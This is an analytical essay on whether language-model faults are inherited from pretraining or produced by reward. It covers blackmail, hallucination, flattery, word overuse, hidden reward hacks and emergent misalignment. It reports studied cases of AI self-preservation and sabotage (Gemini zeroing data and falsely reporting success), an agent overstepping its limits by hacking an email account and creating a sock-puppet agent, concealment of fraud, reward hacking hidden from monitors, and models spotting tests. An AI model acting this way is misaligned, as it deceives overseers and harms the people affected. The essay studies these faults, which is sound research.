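The most useful missing number is the base model's rate of blackmail. The closest figure is the 65% for models that had light chat training and no constitutional documents. That is high for models with no reward training of their own, and it may be the best evidence for inheritance in *Teaching Claude Why*. But the transcripts used for the chat training came from one of Anthropic's production reinforcement learning runs, so the models may have copied something that reward had produced in another model. Researchers could avoid this problem by having the base model continue the blackmail scenario as a document, with several different names for the AI.

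They could also repeat the post-training with suspect rewards removed. Kutasov and colleagues describe such comparisons as a normal way to investigate a problem at Anthropic, but their own argument about blackmail rests on what they added to training. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Blackmail before and during post-training | After removing the suspect rewards |
|---|---|---|
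| Reward for the behavior | Low in the base model, then rises during safety training | Falls if developers remove the faulty safety reward |
| Bad generalization from other training | Low in the base model, then rises during capability training | Falls if developers remove the capability rewards responsible |
| Reversion to the pretraining prior | High in the base model, and safety training does little to reduce it | Changes little |

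A high rate in the base model would be more informative than a low one, because a base model can have a disposition that it doesn't show until after fine-tuning. Pretraining and later training could also both contribute, if later training raised a rate that was already substantial in the base model.

The three explanations also belong in different parts of the earlier table, which compares the amount of relevant post-training with the direction of the reward. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude 4's blackmail belongs in the top row, where there was little relevant training. It goes in the middle column if no reward applied to such situations, or in the right column if rewards for harmlessness weakly opposed it. An accidental reward would put it in the left column, and a side effect of extensive capability training would put it at the bottom of the middle column. However, it is hard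 to judge which training was relevant, because training on 3 million tokens of advice to users reduced misbehavior more than training on 30 million tokens of refusals in scenarios much like the test.

### Newer models and newer failures

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests of this behavior, which would put it at the lower right of the table, where a behavior that reward opposes is rare or gone. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result doesn't guarantee safety in situations the current tests don't cover. Sonnet 4.5, for example, reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

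A model may also refrain from blackmail because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activations into written explanations. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about being tested, some explanations included sentences such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The explanations may be inaccurate, but they are a reason to doubt that a blackmail rate of zero in tests shows how the model would behave outside them.

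*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies for new failures. In simulations, models secretly changed code, helped conceal fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a research team wants to remove the internal representations a model uses to report on itself, and the AI agent running the experiment has already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. None of the five Claude models tested in this scenario interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly, without permission, in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.7 did in 2.

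These rates aren't a fair ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and developed this scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might do worse in scenarios designed around them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, who is closing his startup. The model sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later replaced a record of a $35,000 transfer to Marcus with a vague entry about reserves. In another run, it warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop. Helping Marcus hide the payment looks more like a habit, rewarded in training, of doing what users ask than an imitation of a fictional AI, but Lynch and colleagues did not trace it to any stage of training.

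## Behaviors with more than one source

A behavior, like feathers, can begin for one reason and persist for another, though each of the three explanations for Claude's blackmail attributes it to only one stage of training. Several well-studied habits of language models seem to have begun and persisted for different reasons. The evidence about how a habit started is often much stronger or much weaker than the evidence about what maintains it.

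### Confident false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, and that the usual way of grading models preserves them. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

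The first part of the argument would hold even if the pretraining text contained no mistakes. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can only memorize it. A model that hasn't memorized it has still learned that a specific date usually follows the words "was born on", and a good imitation of the text will include one.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the rest are random errors. A model can take this test without further training if we count every statement to which it gives a high enough probability as one it judges true. They then prove that

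$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test statements it misjudges. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that it could plausibly write. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is only 1/364, because each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges true and how often those statements occur. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. With both terms small, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements should write falsehoods about 20% of the time or more.

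The bound is simpler for arbitrary facts like birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this result that didn't include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

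An assistant can inherit false answers from its base model that the base model didn't get from people. When a model invents a birthday, for example, it copies only the form of the sentence from people and makes up the date. Other errors, such as popular misconceptions, do come from people.

The second part of the argument concerns scoring. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is then $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$, so it would do better to abstain.

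It is less certain that reward during training encourages guessing. Benchmarks grade finished models, and Kalai and colleagues don't show that a training reward with the same scoring made any model guess more. The effect is plausible, because rewards for checkable answers often use the same scale of one and zero. But the incentive varies greatly between questions. A random guess at a birthday scores, on average, only 1/365 of a point more than an admission of ignorance, while a guess on a question that the model gets right half the time scores half a point more. Training might build up a habit of guessing on questions like the second, which then carries over to birthdays, or it might leave the inherited habit unchanged.

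Kalai and colleagues argue, against other writers, that hallucination is inevitable only in well-calibrated base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list of facts, did arithmetic and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training can either reduce or increase hallucination. They cite studies in which preference training reduced some falsehoods, and one in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. To test how scoring affects hallucination, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions and give only one of them credit for saying "I don't know".

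### Flattery

Early evidence conflicted on whether base models flatter users. In 2022 Perez and colleagues reported that base models already told users what they wanted to hear, but a year later nostalgebraist tested other base models and didn't find this. Sharma and colleagues then found in 2023 that the preference data used to train assistants rewarded flattery. This helps explain why assistants flatter people as much as they do, but it is still unclear how often a typical base model would.

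More recent work shows that flattery can also spread when the reward takes no account of it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare this to a Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to track the average value of a trait under natural selection. Let $s$ be 1 for a reply that flatters the user and 0 for any other reply, and let $T$ be the average of $s$, which is the rate of flattery. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a reply. The rate then changes by

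$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose that 20% of replies flatter and that a training step raises their probability by 5% on average. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.05 - 0.2 = 0.01$, so the rate rises to 21%. The equation gives the same answer whether these replies became more likely because a judge rewarded the flattery or because they happened to be more accurate. The full equation has a second term for traits that can change within a fixed reply, such as the activity of an internal feature. This term isn't needed for flattery, because a flattering reply is still flattering after the model changes.

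To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They then gave the trained models wrong suggestions and measured how often changing the suggestion changed the answer.

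When suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. When suggestions had been right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of three runs ended this way. The Price equation accounted closely for the changes, with an average error below 0.016 by the end of training.

Whether the reward was neutral about deference is debatable. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic gets more reward by following suggestions that are right more often than that. Although the reward gave no extra credit for agreeing with the user, it favored agreement until the model learned a better strategy.

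The run at 50% is the most interesting, because a model that always follows such suggestions is wrong half the time. A model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the deferential model could have nearly doubled its reward by doing the arithmetic. It probably no longer tried other methods often enough for reward to strengthen them. If so, the lack of alternatives maintained the habit as much as the reward did.

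This experiment shows one way flattery can grow, but not how much of it large assistants acquire this way. Deferring to a stranger's arithmetic is also quite different from praising a user's bad poem. The model had already been through post-training, so its initial tendency to take suggestions could have come from pretraining or from example answers.

### Overused words

Assistants are known for using words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found 21 words whose use in biomedical abstracts had risen sharply since 2020 for no obvious reason, and which ChatGPT-3.5 used much more than human scientists did. ChatGPT also used them far more often than they appear in Wikipedia, news text or earlier scientific papers. Its developers don't disclose the training data, but it seems unlikely that the model was just matching the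 words' frequency in that data. Juzek and Ward also looked at samples of many varieties of English and found no support for the popular theory that "delve" comes from the varieties spoken by the people who rate answers, such as Nigerian English.

A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with its assistant version, Instruct. Both models received the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. This is a fair test for a base model because continuing documents is what it does best. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the assistant's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million, although the lower figure reflects only one or two uses in the whole sample. The assistant used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813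 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

Post-training therefore probably caused the overuse, at least in this model. The base model could already use the words correctly, but used them much less often.

To test whether raters were responsible, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, where companies often hire raters. Participants compared pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one with many more of the suspect words than the other. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 judgments favored the abstract with more of these words.

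That is a small preference to explain such a large change. Under the formula for preference scores, an abstract that wins 52.4% of the time leads by about 0.10 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best-scoring model would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by $e^{0.96}$, or about 2.6, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. Comparing whole abstracts with a single word is rough, but it suggests that Meta's raters had stronger preferences than these participants, that the penalty was weaker, or that something else in post-training contributed. The assistant had also been trained on example answers, which may have contributed. Juzek and Ward say that this kind of training isn't known to cause overuse, but their comparison can't rule it out.

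The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. The word had the largest percentage increase of any, yet participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Perhaps people had learned to associate the word with AI by the time of the study, whereas the original raters had not.

### Goblins and other inherited tics

A company can investigate such habits more directly because it has the rewards and the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in odd metaphors. By GPT-5.4, responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it.

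The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which partly explained the frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for a nerdy style scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is close to the test that would have helped with Qwen's use of code, and it is good evidence that the reward made these words common.

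OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Developers often reuse a model's own responses as examples, so a word rewarded in one model can appear in the examples used to train the next.

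OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's output. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward and the copied examples may both have contributed. OpenAI gives no figures that would separate their effects. All three sources probably contributed to the habit, because the word came from the base model, reward made it frequent, and demonstrations helped it spread.

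OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering should work fairly well for habits that a word search can find, but it can fail for others. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied what they call hereditary traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. They traced both largely to the teacher model that wrote Gemini's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the trait, while deleting the prompts and answers did not.

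Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carry these traits. Other examples from the same teacher may contain traces that the filter missed, while a different teacher's answers may teach something else. Either way, Gemini's blackmail seems to have come in large part from demonstrations, which Anthropic's three explanations for Claude don't single out. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher. This makes pretraining a more plausible source of outbursts like Gemini's panic over Pokémon, though Engels and Nanda caution that their example prompts may have given the model little information about how to express emotion.

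### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Developers can sometimes catch this because the model discusses the shortcut in its written reasoning. In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly affected by that reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of it.

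Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent.

If we take that 26% as the increase in hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So the penalty did little to discourage the hacks it could detect, and most of the increase was in hacks it couldn't detect. This calculation is approximate because the measures don't count exactly the same thing.

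In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the cause fairly clear. Google's run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, but it gives better evidence for reward as a cause than most studies of finished assistants can. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

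Even here, reward explains the change in frequency better than it explains the origin. The model already did not mention one hack in nine before the penalty had any effect, as expected if reward can only strengthen behavior that already occurs. These omissions might come from pretraining, since programmers rarely annotate their own shortcuts, or from earlier post-training.

The shortcuts themselves may have yet another source. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been pretrained and then trained on Gemini's usual demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. One test asked the model to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it wasn't allowed to edit, and measured how often it cheated. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on this test and the others.

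Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added little to Gemini's rate of cheating on that test. But reward could have shaped the habit indirectly, if the demonstrations came from a model that had learned to cheat during its own reward training. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of pretraining, and Google DeepMind warns that the result may not apply to other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

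### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to unrelated conversations. It is the case where pretraining and later training are hardest to separate. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed desires to harm humans and take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements.

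They explain this the same way as the archaic bird names. People who secretly put security holes in a stranger's program are more likely to be malicious, so the training makes malicious characters more probable. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o fits this explanation. The insecure code came from demonstrations, but what the model later said about harming humans must have come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

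Reward can trigger the same spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and its misconduct increased on all six evaluations of other behavior. The increase began at about the point where the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. They compared this run with one that used the same tasks but discouraged cheating, so practice at coding can't explain the increase.

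The synthetic documents make the source of the behavior harder to identify, because text alone can change how an assistant behaves, even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model might similarly have learned from documents about cheating what kind of assistant cheats. But if the documents had been enough to cause the broader misconduct, it should have appeared before the model began to cheat. The timing suggests that the rewarded cheating triggered it.

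The best evidence for the role of character comes from inoculation prompting, a way of preventing the spread. Researchers keep the same examples of insecure code but change the user's request to ask for it explicitly. Marks and colleagues report that the resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

Some invented numbers show why this should work. Suppose that when a user asks for ordinary code, a malicious programmer inserts a security hole half the time and a decent one does so by accident once in 200 times. One example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of malice by $0.5/0.005 = 100$. If the user has asked for the security hole, perhaps to teach a class, both programmers would supply it about 90% of the time. The example then multiplies the odds by 1, so it is no evidence about the programmer's character.

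A simpler explanation doesn't involve character. A model will often write insecure code if someone asks for it, so the examples may be easy to predict and leave training with little to change, which would also limit the spread. Researchers could test between the two explanations with a prompt that makes insecure code just as probable but still implies malice, such as a request to sabotage a rival's program. If character matters, this prompt should limit the spread much less.

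Soubki and colleagues suggest that trait hitchhiking could be another route to emergent misalignment. Their equation would capture the change, because training makes malicious replies more probable, but it wouldn't explain why rewarding cheating on a coding task should make threats more probable in unrelated conversations. The model must already link the two, and the persona account describes that link.

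Why the misconduct persists once it has spread is less clear. Continued reward for cheating could maintain it, but so could a lack of later training in the situations where it appears. To test these explanations, researchers could stop rewarding the cheating, continue training on unrelated tasks, and see whether the misconduct declines.

### Origin, frequency and persistence

Whether a behavior is inherited or reinforced is therefore too vague a question to have one answer. It is clearer to ask separately how the behavior started, why it is as common as it is, and why training hasn't removed it. The goblins probably started in pretraining, became common because of a badly designed reward, and persisted because of reused example answers. Pretraining explains how invented birthdays started and perhaps most of their frequency, while scoring may explain only why later training hasn't reduced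 them more.

Researchers have recently made the most progress on frequency. Besides the work with the Price equation, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such methods compare successive saved copies of a model, so they can attribute a rise in flattery to a particular stretch of training, but they can't show where the first flattering replies came from. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model that had 8,192 possible pairs of prompts and responses. A trait that tended to accompany rewarded responses became more common, but a trait that no response displayed could not increase.

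It may also be impossible to say what percentage of a habit is inherited, even with perfect data. When the effects of pretraining and reward multiply, there is no correct way to divide the result between them, just as there is no correct way to divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width. Suppose a base model shows a habit 2% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 49, and reward multiplies the odds by 20. The rate rises to about 29%, so subtraction attributes 2 points to pretraining and 27 to reward. If the base model's odds had been half as high, the same reward would have raised the rate from about 1% to about 17%, and subtraction would have attributed only 16 points to reward.

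## What a behavior's origin says about remedies and risk

Developers can often reduce a behavior by changing either the pretraining prior or the later training, regardless of which one caused it. Knowing a behavior's origin is therefore more useful for predicting how widely a remedy will work and how long its effect will last than for predicting whether it will work at all.

### A remedy for each origin

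Developers can try to correct an inherited behavior by changing the pretraining prior or by extending post-training to the situations where the model falls back on it. Kutasov and colleagues tried both on blackmail, and both helped. They warn against training on scenarios that resemble the test. In their experiments, this lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but did not improve the results of a separate automated audit, so it mostly made the problem harder to detect. Wider coverage also needs constant upkeep, because developers keep adding new kinds of tasks to capability training, and ordinary safety data may not generalize to them.

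OpenAI ran a harder test of changing the prior, using its model similar to o4-mini. It trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs behaved well, another on documents in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions scored in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. When the versions acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

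OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Anthropic saw a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories, so the kind of document or the later training more likely explains the difference in results. Anthropic's later rewards pushed in the same direction as its documents, but OpenAI's did not.

The remedy for a behavior learned from demonstrations is to change the examples, as Engels and Nanda did for some of Gemini's traits. The method of choosing examples also matters. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting answers with the preference model that scored Claude's replies in reinforcement learning, and this worked even worse than simply checking that the assistant had resisted temptation. They think the preference model scored answers inaccurately in such situations. A flaw in the reward can therefore also affect the demonstrations.

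Developers should address a reinforced behavior by fixing the reward. The cleanest test so far is probably Google's pair of training runs, in which the model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts only when the penalty depended on its written reasoning. Sometimes the flaw in the reward is hard to spot. Marks and colleagues consider a model that has to keep its instructions confidential. A judge who checks only whether the secret got out will give "I don't know" and "I can't say" the same score, even though "I don't know" is a lie. They predict that training on this lie would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, though as far as they report, nobody has tested this.

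Kutasov and colleagues neither claim nor believe that their methods, including the stories, would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it. An example with invented numbers shows how the stories could delay reward hacking without preventing it. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of coding tasks, and stories about honest AIs lower this to 0.1%. If the reward then doubles the odds of cheating every 100 steps, the model cheats half the time after about 660 steps without the stories and about 1,000 with them.

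They could prevent it by making cheating so rare that it never came up in training, since reward would then have no cheating to strengthen. But a model that cheated in only 0.1% of attempts would still cheat about 100 times in 100,000. OpenAI's experiment offers some evidence on this. Its agent tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and neither set of documents made a clear difference to those results.

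### Is a copied behavior less dangerous?

If Claude's blackmail was copied from a story, it may seem no more alarming than an actor playing a blackmailer. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The assistant copied the behavior from characters in its pretraining text.
2. A model that copies a character does not have the character's goals.
3. A system without those goals can't pursue them persistently or resourcefully.
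4. Behavior that is neither persistent nor resourceful does little harm.
5. So a copied behavior is less dangerous than one that reward has produced.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as having a goal. The third is false, because a model continuing a story about a schemer has to work out what the schemer would do next, including how to get around obstacles. And unlike an actor on stage, a model with a working mailbox can send its threats to real people.

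A model playing a caricature can still be resourceful. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, and it filled in making paperclips. It then worked out its own way to keep the secret. It reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the subject up, and it gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a more serious case described by Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By his account, a Claude agent in a UK AI Security Institute test posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

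People have long used fake supporters online, so the model probably learned the trick from human writing. Its persistence may come more from rewards for finishing tasks. The harm to the maintainer was the same wherever the behavior came from.

Reward can also come to sustain a behavior that began as imitation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes predicting which patterns of thinking training will favor by working out what actions each pattern would lead to, and how much those actions would help the pattern persist into the deployed model. The prediction doesn't depend on where the pattern came from. If imitating a character from a heist film helps a model pass more coding tests, training will make that character more common.

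*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, a conscientious programmer and a con artist might both write good code while someone is checking, but the con artist might stop when the checking does.

### What the argument gets right

Inherited faults have some advantages for safety. If the persona account is right, dangerous behavior should come from familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. The network should also represent an assistant's deceit much as it represents deceit by characters in its pretraining text, since it reuses many of the same features. Researchers can then build detectors from the huge supply of human examples. Before releasing its models, Anthropic already monitors their activations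 for traits such as deception and awareness of being tested.

The model's graders are also less likely to miss an inherited fault. The shop assistant's blazer, for example, was easy to catch. Faults produced by reward are ones the graders missed or liked, so they tend to be harder for graders to see, like the unmentioned shortcuts in Google's run.

This second advantage shrinks as post-training continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model inherits 100 faults from its base model and graders can recognize 90 of them. If post-training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10, the share of inherited faults that graders cannot recognize rises from 10% to just over half (10 of 19).

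Faults learned from reward can be less dangerous than faults inherited from pretraining. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations. It argues that AIs with these motives deserve substantial concern but are in many ways notably safer than "classic schemers", which it describes as intelligent adversaries. Because fiction is full of schemers, a model could inherit scheming from pretraining and learn fitness-seeking from reward.

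### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

Whether an assistant's faults will look familiar depends on how much of its behavior its persona explains. If something else in the network pursues goals, those goals needn't resemble anything in human writing. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how much the persona explains.

The *operating system* view, at one end of the spectrum, treats the network as a neutral program that runs a simulation and the assistant as a person inside it. On this view, all goal-directed behavior comes from the assistant or another simulated character. Post-training can make small changes to the program, such as adding a filter that blocks certain content, but these changes don't give the program goals. If this view is right, making an assistant safe means giving its persona safe intentions.

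At the other end is the *shoggoth* view, named after an alien creature shown in a popular drawing wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly incomprehensible ones, and plays the assistant only because that serves them. It could stop playing the assistant in an unusual enough situation, so a well-behaved persona would guarantee very little about how the network would behave.

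The *router* view is in between. It holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, although no single persona had that aim. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and its goal to be fairly predictable from the training.

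A router that switches between characters could also deceive people without any character lying. In one example, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Both mislead the user, but a detector built from examples of lying might miss the switch.

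The network might also simulate a story in which the assistant is sincerely helpful at first and becomes corrupted later, as in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Examining the assistant's intentions early on would reveal nothing wrong, because the assistant would have no plan to change. The plot would still come from human writing, so some of the same tools might work on it.

The evidence so far counts mainly against the two extremes. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file. Post-trained models usually behave this way outside conversations, with no more sign of consistent goals than a base model shows, and it is hard to see why a shoggoth would behave like that. But when the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on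 making anthrax, also outside any conversation, it changed the subject every time, which a pure text predictor wouldn't do. The assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, which would still fit a looser version of the operating system view.

### Whether inherited character will fade

Marks and colleagues think the persona account held up as post-training grew in 2025, but they base this on an impression rather than a measurement. They expect the account to become substantially less useful if training comes to require behavior that no persona fits, such as interpreting signals from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. The growing amount of text about earlier assistants may counteract this by giving new models a fuller character to imitate.

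The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed fictional forecast, presents the opposite view. In it, a future model first acquires the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but training on long tasks gradually distorts that identity. The model's idea of honesty comes to allow convenient turns of phrase. The model at first gathers information and resources to help people, but reasoning about how they serve that purpose uses computation. Training gradually removes this reasoning, and gathering information and resources become goals in their own right. After more intense training, the original identity is unrecognizable.

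*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a companion to the scenario, gives an argument for expecting models to end up pursuing reward. A model that pursues anything other than a high score will sometimes score lower, and training will keep changing it until it focuses on the score. Kokotajlo also gives the objections that humans don't usually end up pursuing reward for its own sake, and that if the graders are accurate enough, following the developers' rules may always score best. The forecast includes the possibility that pretraining shapes a model's final goals only in a catch-all category, though Kokotajlo says he is extremely uncertain about its whole list of possible goals.

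In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, a defender of the scenario agreed that a heavily trained AI would still contain something homologous to the assistant persona, but that it would look less and less like any persona in the pretraining text, just as mammals' forelimbs came to differ from one another and from their common ancestor's. So the two sides may well agree that what the AI ends up with descends from pretraining personas, and disagree only about how closely it would still resemble them.

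For safety, how much an assistant still resembles characters in human text matters more than whether its behavior came from them. The closer the resemblance, the more we can hope that its faults will be familiar and that detectors built from human examples will keep working. A whale's flipper and a human arm have the same evolutionary origin, but someone who had studied only human arms would have trouble predicting how a whale swims.

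Reward can produce faults without any human text to copy. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat game that put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. Redwood Research sees recent language models moving in this direction, and describes their misbehavior as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions and people would be unable to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

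According to Field, part of the concern is that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano added that models can detect tests and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

If this is right, fixing rewards will become more urgent as reward training grows. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes Christiano's view that removing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

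A model could learn to game a grader from human text, though, since students cram for exams and employees behave better when inspectors visit. Gaming a grader therefore doesn't by itself show that inherited character is fading. The change Christiano describes could be a new goal that reward has created, or an inherited character that reward has made more common.

### Observations that would favor each side

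Cross-tuning could help here if researchers swapped rewards instead of demonstrations. They could train each of two base models with each of two graders that have different known blind spots. Faults that varied with the grader would suggest an effect of reward, while faults that varied with the base model would suggest inheritance. Repeating the comparison at several training lengths would test the forecast that inherited character fades. If it does, differences between base models trained with the same grader should shrink as training gets longer.

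Researchers could also test the persona account by building a deception detector from examples of human deceit in pretraining text and trying it on each new generation of models. If the detector kept working as post-training grew, that would support the account. If it began to miss deception confirmed by other means, something less human might be responsible. One commenter on the post suggested a version of this test for routers, which would check whether a detector built from the assistant's ordinary lies also catches a switch like the one from Alice to Bob.

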